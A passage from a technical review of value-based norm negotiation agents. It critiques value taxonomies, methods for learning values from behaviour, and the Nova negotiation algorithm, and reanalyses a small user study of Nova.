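Osman and d'Inverno expect the people concerned to agree on the concepts in the taxonomy and engineers to turn them into formulas for its properties. Their own example shows how this can go wrong. Their formula for balanced give and take is satisfied when a member's requests exceed the member's offers, and satisfaction rises with the ratio of requests to offers, so the member who requests the most relative to what they offer scores highest. This is presumably a mistake, but the single mothers would be unlikely to catch it, because they discussed the words and not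 the ratio.

Osman and d'Inverno require the importance of a concept to be an average of the importances directly below it. If privacy has one property with an importance of 0.9 and an engineer adds a minor one with 0.1, a simple average cuts the importance of privacy to 0.5, even though nobody cares about it any less. A concept with no property yet, like "fair reward" in the uHelp taxonomy, doesn't affect the alignment score.

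### Four friends and a car

When the parties are choosing among a short list of options, they can skip the properties and score each option directly. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) gives each party a table with a score for every option under every value, and weights for the values that add up to 1. In its example, four friends are choosing between travelling by private car and car sharing. They care about power, tradition and safety, which the table below lists in that order, and they score each option from 1 (worst) to 7 (best) under each value. A friend's overall score for an option is a weighted sum, as in the agency's utility function, but over values instead of issues.

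| Friend | Private car | Car sharing | Weights | Overall, private car to car sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7, 7, 7 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 7 to 1 |
| Second | 6, 3, 3 | 2, 5, 5 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 3.6 to 4.4 |
| Third | 2, 1, 3 | 6, 7, 3 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 2.1 to 5.3 |
| Fourth | 1, 1, 1 | 7, 7, 7 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 1 to 7 |

For the second friend, the private car's score is 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.6.

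The first and fourth friends disagree about what the values mean in this case. The first thinks the private car is better on all three and the fourth thinks it is worse on all three, so changing the weights, for example by ranking safety above tradition, would not change which option either of them prefers.

The second friend thinks a private car gives him more power, because he can decide where to go and when, but he is used to sharing and doesn't think he drives well. His choice depends on the weights, and he prefers the private car once power gets more than a third of the total. With the first friend's weights, he would score the private car at 4.2 and car sharing at 3.8, so he would switch to the private car. The two friends therefore disagree partly about how important each value is, and discussing their priorities could settle the disagreement.

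The third friend gives power more weight than anyone else does, but associates it with car sharing. If the first friend persuaded him to value power even more, he would want to share a car even more. An agent that knew only the label "power" and the weights would wrongly expect these two friends to agree.

The table doesn't show where a score came from. The second friend's reasons appear in the text of the example but not in his numbers. If somebody proposes a taxi, his agent can't score it without asking him again, whereas an agent with a taxonomy could at least check the taxi against the properties in it. This matters for norms because bargaining keeps producing options that nobody scored in advance.

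### Where the numbers come from

Someone has to choose which values to include before anyone can define and weight them. Osman and d'Inverno describe two ways of choosing. In the uHelp project, fairness emerged from design meetings with potential users, while in their work with doctors and firefighters, the institutions supplied the values.

Surveys are one source of an agent's values. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues use value systems for 36 countries that Lera-Leri and colleagues estimated from the 2017 European Values Study. The two values are religiosity and permissiveness, and a country's weights are the shares of respondents who do and don't find religion important in their lives. The scores come from what each group thinks of divorce and of homosexual couples as parents. This method takes little effort and covers a whole continent, but it counts everyone who isn't religious as permissive,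 including people who are neither.

A second source is the reasons people give for their choices. In 2020 the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked residents to assess six energy policies, such as leaving the matter to the market or letting residents generate their own power, and then to choose the motivations behind their answers. Other researchers had estimated value systems from these answers, and Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues use the value systems of 876 participants. These cover five values, including cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, and self-determination. The table entries are closer to what people had in mind than survey answers about religion, but each entry is only a 1 or 0 that records whether a value is relevant to a policy, not how well the policy serves it.

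Experts can also judge cases. Osman describes a study with Hospital del Mar in Barcelona, in which doctors mark whether an action taken on a patient promotes, demotes or doesn't affect each of four values from medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. An algorithm then searches for the formulas that best fit the doctors' answers. The doctors don't have to define justice, which would probably be much harder for them than recognising it in a case.

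### Learning values from behaviour

People often can't say what weights they use, so researchers have tried to infer them from what people do. A single choice reveals little. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver who cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability. A route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. With efficiency counted twice, the city route totals −5.6 and the highway −5.4, so the driver takes the highway even though it is less efficient. An observer who saw only this trip might conclude that the driver cares more about sustainability.

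Their method first learns what each value means, then learns the weights. For each value, it uses pairs of action sequences, such as two routes, and each pair has a number between 0 and 1 for how much better the first serves the value than the second (0.5 is a tie). Through preference-based reinforcement learning, a neural network learns to score individual steps so that the totals reproduce these comparisons. The scores for different values later have to be added together, so the sizes of the differences matter and a plain ranking wouldn't be enough.

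The method learns the weights through inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it, rather than finding the behaviour that earns the most of a given reward. The reward it looks for is a weighted sum of the value scores.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In one, a firefighter in a burning high-rise balances professionalism, which includes not taking reckless risks, against "proximity", which means saving as many people as possible at all costs. In the other, drivers choose routes through part of Shanghai's road network. To measure accuracy, they checked how often the learned model ranked two action sequences in the same order as the simulated agent did, using 1,000 random pairs.

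| | Firefighters | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Values | professionalism, proximity | sustainability, comfort, efficiency |
| Comparisons used for training | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Accuracy with learned meanings and true weights | over 98% | 100% |
| Accuracy with learned meanings and learned weights | over 99% | at least 95% |

The method recovered the firefighters' weights almost exactly. It did worse with the drivers, because roads that save time also tend to save fuel. One simulated driver had weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency. The method estimated these as 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45, but still predicted 95% of the driver's preferences.

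Mistaking a principal's wish to save time for a wish to save fuel hardly matters if the agent only chooses routes, but it matters a good deal if the agent negotiates norms. If someone proposes a norm that favours slow vehicles with low fuel consumption, saving fuel no longer saves time, and the agent would give up some of its principal's time for a value the principal doesn't hold. High accuracy in predicting choices is therefore weak evidence that an agent knows its principal's reasons.

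These figures are also close to a best case. The simulated agents choose strictly by their values, and the researchers computed the comparisons from the true scores, whereas people would have to give rough ratings. They learned the weights from the agents' complete decision rules rather than a limited sample of their behaviour, and nobody has the complete rules for a real person. Their earlier paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), tried a related method on real data, but only for one-off choices. There is no comparable accuracy figure for real people making sequences of decisions.

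The method also assumes that everyone means roughly the same thing by each value. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps this assumption for a whole society, with one shared meaning for each value and different priorities for each group. This makes the groups easy to compare, and may be reasonable in a profession with common training, but the assumption fails for the four friends. If they averaged their tables to get a shared meaning, the private car would score 4, 3 and 3.5, and car sharing 4, 5 and 4. Car sharing would then be at least as good on every value, so no weights could represent the first friend's preference for the private car by 7 to 1.

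### Norms as constraints, values as objectives

All these encodings make serving a value a matter of degree, but an agent either complies with a norm or violates it. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (Sileno and Zurek, 2026) builds a theory on this difference, treating norms as constraints and values as objectives. The norms define a set of acceptable actions, and the agent picks the one that best serves its values. The agent can still violate a norm, as in any normative multi-agent system.

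An agent can't judge a norm the way it judges an action, because a norm only removes options. If the agent already makes the best choice by its own values, and nobody else's behaviour changes, a norm can't improve its result and may make it worse. Any benefit has to come from restricting other agents or preventing the agent's own mistakes. The legal department, for example, wants a ban on disclosure to restrain physicians, so its agent has to predict what physicians will do with and without the ban to judge how much it would help.

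Of the five encodings, only the preferences over states include such a prediction, and it is crude. The alignment formula averages over all the paths a norm allows, but agents with their own values will choose some paths and avoid others. A norm that allows one excellent path and nine terrible ones gets a bad average, even if every agent would choose the excellent one.

Sileno and Zurek also propose a test for whether an agent should endorse a norm, as distinct from obeying it. The agent sets a minimum for each value. An obligation is strongly acceptable if the required action meets every minimum, strongly unacceptable if it meets none, and weakly acceptable otherwise. Suppose the hospital administration cares equally about privacy, safety and security and sets a minimum of 0.3 for each. An obligation to show officers full records scores 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on these values, and one to show them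 records without names scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. The weighted sum is higher for full records, at 0.5 compared with 0.43. But only the obligation to show records without names is strongly acceptable, because under the threshold test a high security score can't make up for a privacy score below the minimum.

Many people think about some values this way, and weights alone can't express it. But the test is coarse, since a norm that misses one minimum out of ten gets the same grade as one that misses nine. Sileno and Zurek offer it as a sketch and haven't tried it on real norms. The test would also need a source for the minimums, which may be harder to learn from behaviour than weights because a person who has never had to go below a minimum hasn't shown where it is.

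## Making offers from values: the Nova method

An agent that knows its principal's values still has to decide what to offer, when to concede and when to accept. The social delegation cycle doesn't specify how, but *Nova* does, and its agents don't need a utility for every possible set of norms. An agent takes the norm its opponent has just offered, edits it in ways that serve its principal's values, and arranges the edited versions in a graph from least to most attractive. It makes its first offers from the attractive end and works back towards the opponent's offer as time runs out. Aydoğan and colleagues give nearly everything a programmer needs to rebuild the method, but some of their printed rules need repairs because they don't produce the behaviour described.

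### Shared words, private judgements

*Nova* keeps its knowledge in ontologies, which are formal vocabularies of a domain that also record how the terms are related. All the agents share a public ontology, which contains the names of the roles, actions and values. Roles form a hierarchy. For example, a physician is a kind of hospital staff, and "government officer" is a narrower role than "government agency", which is narrower than "everyone".

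Each agent also has a private ontology for its principal's judgements. There are three kinds of entry:

- `pro(consent, privacy)` means that getting a patient's consent promotes privacy.
- `dem(access, privacy)` means that reading patients' records demotes privacy.
- `pref(written_consent, verbal_consent, privacy)` means that written consent is better for privacy than verbal consent.

Finally, the agent has a weight for each value, and the weights add up to 1. This representation adds pairwise preferences to the simple encoding with labels and links. A principal can state that written consent is better for privacy, but not how much better.

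### When a norm promotes a value

The entries cover single propositions, such as reading a record, and *Nova* has rules for combining them. "Not X" promotes a value if X demotes it. "X and Y" promotes a value only if both parts do. For example, a duty to log out and wash one's hands doesn't promote privacy, because hand-washing doesn't affect privacy.

The agent judges a whole norm by comparing its content with its condition. A commitment or an authorisation promotes a value if its content promotes the value and the agent prefers, with respect to that value, the content to the condition. A prohibition promotes a value if its content demotes the value and the agent prefers, with respect to that value, the condition to the content. The rules for demoting a value are symmetric.

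For instance, the commitment to log out of shared computers promotes privacy, because logging out promotes privacy and is better for privacy than using a shared computer. Aydoğan and colleagues also conclude that banning physicians from reading the files of patients they aren't treating demotes patient safety, because reading files promotes it. A defender of the ban would reply that the loss is tiny, but the ontology can't express that.

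The comparison with the condition causes trouble for one of the most common kinds of norm. Consider open access for everyone:

`a(everyone, hospital_administration, true, access_patient_information)`

Aydoğan and colleagues state that this norm demotes privacy. Under their definition, it does so only if the agent prefers "true" to reading records. But the definition of preference covers only propositions and combinations of them, and the grammar for norms treats "true" as a separate symbol, so no rule can produce a preference involving it. Taken literally, the definition means that unconditional norms, including those for R1 and R2, neither promote nor demote anything. The simplest repair is to skip the comparison when the condition is "true" and judge the norm by its content alone, which gives the results the paper describes.

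The rules for negation also need care. An agent that prefers written to verbal consent also prefers written consent to "no verbal consent", which is sensible. But the same rule applies to harmful actions, so an agent that considers reading a record less bad for privacy than sharing it would also prefer reading the record to *not* sharing it.

### Three ways to edit a norm

An agent can edit a norm by changing who it applies to, its condition, its content, or its type. An edit is an "improving step" if it makes the offer better with respect to one of the agent's values.

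**Changing the actor.** An agent prefers a norm to apply to a narrower role if the norm demotes its value, and to a wider role if the norm promotes it. An agent that cares about privacy would rather authorise only the agency than everyone, and would rather ban everyone than only the agency. The definitions also let an agent change the object, but they contain no rule for ranking objects, so an agent that follows them has no reason to make a norm hold towards the patient instead of the administration.

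**Changing the condition or content.** The agent can strengthen a norm that promotes a value or weaken one that demotes it. A norm is stronger than another of the same type between the same parties if it is in force whenever the other is and satisfying it always satisfies the other. For example, adding the condition "case" to an authorisation for open access weakens the authorisation, which helps privacy. The agent can also replace a condition or content with one it prefers, such as written instead of verbal consent.

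Aydoğan and colleagues call an authorisation to read *or share* records stronger than an authorisation only to read them, which matches ordinary usage because the holder can do more. But their definition makes the broader authorisation weaker, because an officer who only shares records satisfies it but not the narrower one. An agent that followed the definition would add sharing rights to protect privacy. The test for strength needs to reverse how it treats the content of an authorisation.

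The method also swaps in preferred content regardless of the norm's type. Logging out is better for privacy than using a shared computer, so changing a ban on using shared computers into a ban on logging out counts as an improvement for privacy. For prohibitions, the agent should swap in the content it likes less.

**Changing the type.** If a norm demotes a value, the agent can change the norm's type so that it promotes the value. Commitments and authorisations promote values under the same rule, so this step always changes a norm to or from a prohibition. An agent therefore never has a reason to turn an authorisation into a commitment, although the difference between a right and a duty matters to the person who holds it.

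None of these steps adds a norm to an offer. If the agency opens with a single authorisation, the hospital can edit it or turn it into a prohibition, but can't make acceptance conditional on a second norm, such as the companion prohibition on officers reading files without a case.

### The graph of offers

The agent builds a graph in which each node is an offer and an arrow leads from an offer to each improved version of it. The graph starts from the opponent's first offer. The agent tries each kind of step on that offer, then on the results, and continues until it can't improve anything. It leaves out any arrow that would create a loop.

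To score an arrow, the agent adds and subtracts weights as in the simple encoding, but it judges the change from one offer to the next instead of a whole norm:

`score(step) = Σ (weights of values served) − Σ (weights of values set back)`

Only steps with a positive score enter the graph.

In the paper's worked example, the hospital administration defends privacy against the agency. Suppose its weights are 0.7 for privacy and 0.3 for national security. Narrowing access from everyone to only the agency promotes privacy but harms security, so it scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Widening access again would score −0.4, so the administration never considers it.

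An offer's own score is the total along the path that leads to it from the start. If there are several paths, the agent uses the one with the highest total. This rule is essential because a short path can give an offer too low a score. Suppose the opponent opens with unconditional access for everyone. The agent can reach a total ban in one step, by changing the type, for a score of 0.4. It can reach access for a single officer with a case in three steps, by narrowing the role twice and adding the condition, for a score of 1.2. If these were the only paths, an agent that puts privacy first would rank admitting one officer above admitting nobody.

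There is a longer path to the total ban, however. The agent can narrow the authorisation to one officer with a case (1.2), turn it into a ban on that officer (1.6), drop the condition (2.0), and widen the ban to the agency (2.4) and then to everyone (2.8). This gives the ban the highest score in the graph:

| Steps | Norms on reading patient records | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Authorise everyone | 0 |
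| 1 | Authorise the agency; authorise everyone with a case | 0.4 |
| 2 | Authorise an officer; authorise the agency with a case | 0.8 |
| 3 | Authorise an officer with a case | 1.2 |
| 4 | Ban an officer with a case | 1.6 |
| 5 | Ban an officer; ban the agency with a case | 2.0 |
| 6 | Ban the agency; ban everyone with a case | 2.4 |
| 7 | Ban everyone | 2.8 |

Some of these norms are odd. "Ban an officer with a case" prohibits reading only after the officer has presented a case, so it doesn't apply to an officer who never presents one. The type step keeps the old condition even when it no longer makes sense, and the agent ranks the result above the sensible norm it came from.

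The ranking also depends on the agent finding the long path. In the printed algorithm, the agent adds an arrow only if it leads to an offer that isn't in the graph yet, so each offer keeps only the first path the agent finds. If the agent tried the type change first, the total ban would stay at 0.4. The printed order, which tries roles first and types last, gives the right scores in this example but doesn't guarantee them in general. The paper's picture of a graph has an offer with two arrows leading to it, so the algorithm should add an arrow to an existing offer whenever this doesn't create a loop.

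The graph can become very large. The table has twelve norms, and an offer containing five norms with twelve versions each would have nearly 250,000 combinations. Aydoğan and colleagues acknowledge that building the whole graph may take a long time when the opponent opens with the agent's worst outcome.

### Conceding and accepting

The agent concedes by moving back towards the start of the graph. An offer's depth is the number of steps on the longest path to it, and at each turn the agent calculates a target depth:

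`target depth = maximum depth × t_c / t_d`

Aydoğan and colleagues define t_d as the deadline and t_c as the "current negotiation time". They describe an agent that starts at the maximum depth and comes down, which matches their formula only if t_c is the time remaining. If t_c were the time elapsed, the target would start at zero and rise, so the agent would begin by giving its opponent everything and then become increasingly demanding. With t_c as the time remaining, a maximum depth of 7 and five minutes to negotiate, the target is 7 at the start, 5.6 after one minute, 2.8 after three minutes and 0 at the deadline. The paper doesn't specify how to round these numbers.

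On each turn, the agent does the following:

1. If the opponent's latest offer isn't in the graph, it adds the offer and extends the graph from there.
2. It calculates the target depth and finds all the offers at that depth.
3. It keeps those with the highest score.
4. If several are left, it picks the one most similar to the opponent's latest offer.
5. It accepts the opponent's offer if that scores at least as much as the offer it has picked. Otherwise it makes its own offer.

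Choosing by similarity is a simple substitute for a model of the opponent. The agent doesn't know what the opponent wants, but it assumes that the opponent likes offers similar to the opponent's last request. The remaining candidates all have the same score, so the agent loses nothing, as measured by its own scores, by choosing this way.

The similarity measure comes from *Learning consumer preferences using semantic similarity* (Aydogan and Yolum, 2007), which developed it to compare services. Identical terms have a similarity of 1, and similarity falls by a fixed amount for each node on the path between two terms in the ontology. *Nova* takes a weighted sum of the similarities for the subject, condition, content and type. The function compares only one of each per offer, so it works only for offers with one norm. To compare larger offers, the agent would first have to decide which norms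 correspond.

The use of depth goes back to *Heuristics for using CP-nets in utility-based negotiation without knowing utilities* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2014). A CP-net compactly records preferences such as "near a mountain I'd rather go in winter, elsewhere in summer". It lets an agent compare some outcomes but not others. In one example, a traveller's preferences about location, season and length of stay produce a graph of 18 holidays, with a greatest depth of 9. The agent estimates a holiday's utility by dividing its depth by the greatest depth, so a holiday at depth 4 has an estimated utility of 4/9, or 0.44.

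This works reasonably well for holidays. Aydoğan and colleagues proved that the estimates never contradict the traveller's stated preferences, and in their experiments agents using these estimates negotiated almost as well as agents with complete preferences. They also pointed out a weakness: the agent treats a summer week by the sea and three summer weeks near historical sites as equally good because both have a depth of 7, even though fewer holidays beat the week by the sea.

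*Nova* differs from the holiday graph in two ways. Each step in the holiday graph replaces one feature with another that the traveller prefers, so it is an improvement overall. A step in *Nova* may help one value and harm another, so the agent uses the weights to decide whether it is an improvement. The holiday graph also starts from the traveller's worst outcome, while the graph in *Nova* starts wherever the opponent does.

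### From open access to one officer

Aydoğan and colleagues illustrate the method with a four-turn exchange about reading patient records. The paper gives no scores, but they follow from the rules if the hospital weights privacy at 0.7 and security at 0.3, and the agency does the reverse:

| Turn | Offer | Hospital's score | Agency's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency opens | Authorise the agency | 0 | 2.0 |
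| Hospital replies | Ban the agency | 2.0 | 0 |
| Agency replies | Authorise the agency with a case | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Hospital replies | Authorise an officer with a case | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The agency opens by asking for agency-wide access, so the hospital's graph starts one step further along than in the earlier table and has a maximum depth of 6. The hospital changes the type to a ban. The agency changes it back to an authorisation, but accepts the condition that it present a case. The hospital keeps the authorisation and the condition but narrows the role to a single officer, and this becomes the agreed norm.

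The exchange doesn't specify times, but with a five-minute deadline, the concession rule would produce the hospital's moves if the hospital replied after about 50 seconds and again after about 3 minutes 20 seconds. At 50 seconds the target depth is 5, and two offers at that depth have the same score, a ban on the agency and a ban on everyone with a case. Suppose each difference from the agency's offer lowers the similarity of the part where it occurs by 0.2, and the four parts have equal weight. The ban on the agency differs only in type, so its similarity is 0.95. The ban on everyone with a case also differs in role and condition, so its similarity is 0.85. The hospital therefore proposes the ban on the agency.

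At 3 minutes 20 seconds the target depth is 2, and the only offer at that depth is to authorise an officer with a case. It scores 0.8 and the agency's latest offer scores 0.4, so the hospital makes a counteroffer. If the agency had waited until 4 minutes 10 seconds, the target depth would have been 1 and the hospital would have accepted access for the whole agency with a case.

The final norm is a compromise between the first two offers. It is also exactly the authorisation that the agency originally wanted for R3, because the agency started by asking for more than it needed.

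The method doesn't cover how the agency came up with its opening offer. The algorithm always works from an offer the opponent has already made, so two agents that had only this algorithm could never start negotiating. A programmer would have to add a rule for the opening offer, such as proposing the principal's favourite norm.

### Steps without sizes

In every row of the exchange, the two scores add up to 2.0 because each step in the example serves one of the two values and sets the other back, and the two sides' weights mirror each other. Any gain for one side is therefore an equal loss for the other, so by these scores, no deal is better than another for the two sides together.

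This is a serious limitation, because finding such deals is the point of negotiating over values. The agency probably has a case whenever it needs a record, so a requirement to present a case hinders it little and protects many patients. Suppose the requirement improves privacy by 0.9 and sets security back by only 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agents multiplied each weight by the size of the change, the hospital would score the requirement at 0.7 × 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.6 and the agency would score it at 0.3 × 0.9 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.2, so both would want it. In *Nova* the hospital scores it at 0.4 and the agency at −0.4, so the agency treats it as a concession.

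*Nova* can find a deal that benefits both sides only if some step helps one value without affecting the other. For example, replacing verbal with written consent might improve privacy without affecting security, so the hospital would score it at 0.7 and the agency at 0.3. Whether the agents find such deals depends on whether their principals recorded small effects or treated them as no effect.

Counting steps causes further problems:

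- The scores depend on how finely somebody has drawn the ontology. In the table of twelve norms, authorising an officer and authorising the agency with a case both score 0.8. If a designer adds a regional office between the agency and the officer, the officer is one more step away and scores 1.2, although neither norm has changed.
- An agent's "concession" can be an improvement. An offer two steps from the start scores 1.4 if each step scores 0.7, while an offer three steps from the start scores 1.2 if each step scores 0.4. The agent chooses by depth before it considers the score, so it proposes the offer worth 1.2 first and then concedes the one worth 1.4.
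- An agent may never act on its most important value. With weights of 0.45 for privacy, 0.3 for safety and 0.25 for security, any restriction that helps privacy and sets the other two back scores −0.1, however much it would help and however little it would harm.

The concession problem is easy to fix, since the agent could set a target score instead of a target depth. Fixing the other problems requires information about sizes. The preferences over states that Sierra and colleagues use would supply this information, but somebody would have to provide many more numbers.

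Aydoğan and colleagues considered testing *Nova* against agents from an established negotiation competition but chose not to, because those agents would have needed a utility for every element of a norm. A *Nova* agent can represent the same principal in many negotiations because the principal's values and weights stay the same and only the links between actions and values depend on the domain. An auditor can also trace the final norm back to the opening offer and see which value each edit served, which makes the result much easier to question than a total utility of 0.63.

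### The advantage of an extreme opening

Because the graph starts from the opponent's first offer, the opponent influences what the agent counts as a good result. Aydoğan and colleagues note that an extreme opening makes the graph larger, while a reasonable one narrows the search. They expect the agent to concede slowly after an extreme opening and to seem less collaborative than it would after a reasonable one.

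The corrected concession formula leads to a different conclusion about speed. In the hospital example, the agent's favourite norm is a total ban whatever the opening, and by the deadline its target is back at the opponent's first offer. The further apart these are, the more steps the agent has to concede in the same time. Assume again that there are five minutes, and consider when the hospital would itself offer access for an officer with a case:

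| Agency's opening demand | Maximum depth | Depth of the compromise | Hospital offers the compromise after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorise an officer | 5 | 1 | 4 min |
| Authorise the agency | 6 | 2 | 3 min 20 s |
| Authorise everyone | 7 | 3 | 2 min 51 s |

When the agency demands more at the start, it gets the compromise sooner and has more time left to push for something better. The expectation of slow concessions would make sense if the agent conceded one step per turn, because a deeper graph would then take more turns.

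The agent also has no minimum acceptable offer. At the deadline the target depth is 0, which is the opponent's opening demand. That demand scores the same as the agent's own next offer, so the agent accepts it. An opponent who knows the rule can therefore ask for unconditional access for everyone, repeat the demand for five minutes and get it. The hospital would have done better to walk away, because without a deal the records presumably stay closed.

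The method lacks a disagreement outcome. If the principal states which norms would be worse than no deal, the agent can stop conceding before it reaches them. It could also start its graph from its own worst acceptable norm, as in the holiday example, so that the opponent's opening offer no longer affects the scale.

Later offers can also distort the scores, because many are neither better nor worse than the start of the graph. Suppose the agency opens by asking for unconditional access for itself, then proposes access for everyone with a case, a warrant and written consent. No series of improving steps connects the two offers in either direction, so the new offer becomes a second starting point. It scores 0, the same as the agency's opening, however strict its conditions are. Aydoğan and colleagues do not allow for this case. They argue that a new offer is either better than the start, so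 the graph already contains it, or worse, so the agent can link it to the start.

### What the method leaves out

*Nova* doesn't include sanctions. The agents negotiate what a physician owes the administration but not what happens if she fails to deliver. Aydoğan and colleagues describe sanctions as an interesting addition, but an agent would then have to judge whether a sanction is severe enough to change behaviour, and the ontology has no information about that.

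The method also has no group norms. If a whole ward has a duty to keep its records up to date, the person who does the work may not be the person who is accountable if it doesn't get done. A norm in *Nova* has one subject, who fills both roles. The method also lacks explicit deadlines within norms and the technical measures, such as access controls, that a hospital would combine with its rules.

The protocol allows any number of parties, but Aydoğan and colleagues tried the method only with two parties and one norm, and left larger negotiations for future work. The agent chooses the offer most similar to the latest one it received, and it is unclear how this should work with three parties. If the legal department spoke last, the administration would pick an offer that resembles the legal department's, even if only the agency still needed convincing. The agent would probably need to track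 each party's offers separately.

Later researchers don't seem to have changed the algorithm. In January 2026 the publisher's page for *Nova* listed 11 citations, and the closest recent work has a different aim. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Singh, who also worked on *Nova*, sets out a research agenda for keeping a system's norms in line with its members' values as both change. It treats negotiation as one way to establish the first set of norms. After that, the system would measure how far norms and values have drifted apart, generate candidate changes to conditions, sanctions or priorities, and let the members deliberate over them. The paper lists this as an open challenge because existing methods usually revise norms when they are ineffective or people break them, not when they conflict with people's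 values. *Nova*'s edits could generate some of the candidate changes, but none that involve sanctions.

*RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents a negotiation system for robots that need the same thing at the same time, such as a lift. Each robot has a ranking of its user's ethical dispositions, which can vary with context. Its offers include facts about its user, such as an injury or old age, and each new offer reveals more. The other robot accepts if, by its own user's ethics, these facts outweigh its user's situation. In one example, Alice's robot scores Bob's age at 2 and Alice's injury and fear of flying at 4, so it doesn't give way.

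In tests with real robots, pairs reached an agreement in more than 73% of scenarios and took 0.67 seconds on average. The robots only had to agree on who goes first on a single occasion, which is much simpler than agreeing on a norm that will apply to every patient. But they give each other reasons, while a *Nova* agent sends only the norm it wants, so its opponent has to guess why. Aydoğan and colleagues suggest that their agent could also disclose which values it puts first and why it can't accept an offer. They cite experiments in which negotiators who could ask about each other's objectives reached more beneficial agreements.

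## What happened when people negotiated with a value-based agent

To test *Nova*, Aydoğan and colleagues had sixteen computer science students negotiate with it over access to patient records. Each student played the government agency, and the software played the hospital administration. More students reached a deal with the *Nova* agent than with a simpler agent, but the deals seem to have been no better.

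### The set-up

Each student built offers on a web page, using drop-down menus to choose who the norm covers, whether they "may" or "should not" do something, which action, and when. The student always made the opening offer, so it didn't matter that a *Nova* agent has no rule for making one. The two sides then exchanged offers until one accepted or five minutes ran out.

The students' instructions explained that the agency puts national security above privacy, then ranked the menu options for them. "May" was better than "should not", and the whole agency was better than a single officer. Among the actions, modifying data was best, then sharing it, then reading it. Among the types of data, full patient records were best, then personal information, then medical history. The six possible conditions ranged from "always" (the best) to "patient gives consent" (the worst). In practice, the students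 negotiated from a list of positions rather than from their own values, and only the software reasoned from values.

Aydoğan and colleagues randomly assigned the students to two settings. In the "challenging" setting, seven students had to win unconditional access to any patient's data, for the agency or at least for one officer. In the "concession" setting, nine students could settle for access by one officer. They could also offer to show that the patient was involved in a national security case, but they couldn't provide a warrant or the patient's consent.

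Every student negotiated once with the *Nova* agent and once with a baseline agent, without knowing which was which. The baseline opens with the most demanding offer in its graph and then concedes one step per turn, however much time is left. If several offers are at the same depth, it picks one at random. The *Nova* agent adjusts the pace of its concessions to the time left, and chooses among offers at the same depth by their score and similarity to the student's last offer.

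The baseline is also a value-based agent, since it moves through a graph of offers ordered by the hospital's values. The trial therefore compares two ways of conceding, and can't show whether an agent that reasons about values does better than one that doesn't.

### The results

Aydoğan and colleagues used five measures. The first, social welfare, is the average of the two sides' scores for the outcome, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The hospital's score comes from its graph, and the agency's from the ranking in the students' instructions. The second measure is the number of rounds, and the third is the students' rating of each agreement from 0 to 10. The other two come from three statements that the students rated on a seven-point scale. The collaboration score combines the ratings for whether the opponent took the student's values seriously and whether it worked with the student towards a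 deal. The transparency score is the rating for "The opponent negotiated in a way that made sense to me".

| Average | Challenging, *Nova* | Challenging, baseline | Concession, *Nova* | Concession, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social welfare | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Rounds | 8.71 | 11 | 8.56 | 9.78 |
| User rating | 6.43 | 3.71 | 7.78 | 4.56 |
| Collaboration | 4.50 | 3.21 | 4.78 | 3.33 |
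| Transparency | 4.86 | 4.71 | 4.78 | 4.00 |

*Nova* did better in all ten comparisons, but only the differences in user rating, collaboration and transparency in the concession setting are statistically significant at the 5% level. For social welfare, the p-values are 0.08 in the challenging setting and 0.09 in the concession setting. A p-value of 0.08 means that a difference at least this large would turn up 8% of the time if the two agents were equally good. The differences in the number of rounds could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27 and 0.37).

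The welfare differences are large, about one standard deviation in both settings, and would matter if they held up in a bigger trial. But seven or nine people are too few to tell whether they would. The three significant results also come from the same nine students, so they shouldn't count as three separate findings.

### More deals, but not better ones

Three students in each setting failed to reach an agreement with the baseline. Aydoğan and colleagues mention no failures with *Nova*. They conclude that their agent "reaches better agreements", but the failures can account for the whole difference in welfare. If a failed negotiation scored 0, the published averages imply the following averages for the deals that students did complete with the baseline:

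`challenging: 0.28 × 7 / 4 = 0.49`

`concession: 0.33 × 9 / 6 = 0.495`

These are calculations from rounded figures, so they could be off by about 0.01. Both are practically the same as *Nova*'s 0.50.

The welfare measure could hardly have detected better agreements. The students' instructions were close to the reverse of what the hospital wanted, so one side could gain only if the other lost. In the four-turn exchange over patient records, the two sides' scores added up to the same total for every offer. When the total is fixed like this, a complete ban and completely open access both average 0.5, and social welfare is half the share of negotiations that end in a deal. For the baseline, that would be 0.29 in the challenging setting and 0.33 in the concession setting, almost exactly the published figures.

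The result also depends on scoring a failed negotiation as 0 for both sides. The trial didn't specify what would happen if the sides failed to agree, but the records would presumably stay closed, which is bad for the agency and close to ideal for a hospital that puts privacy first. If a failure scored 0 for the agency and 1 for the hospital, its social welfare would be 0.5, and *Nova*'s advantage on this measure would disappear.

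The number of failures is better evidence for *Nova* than the averages are. If all sixteen students reached a deal with *Nova*, then the six students who failed to reach a deal with one of the agents all failed with the baseline. If those six had been equally likely to fail with either agent, all six failures would have been with the same agent only about 3% of the time (2 × ½⁶).

Every student had instructions to negotiate with the *Nova* agent first. Practice should have helped them against the baseline, so the trial may understate *Nova*'s advantage. But students who had just got access to the records may have been less willing to accept a ban in the next negotiation. Having half the students start with the baseline would have made it possible to separate these effects.

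### Why the baseline got stuck

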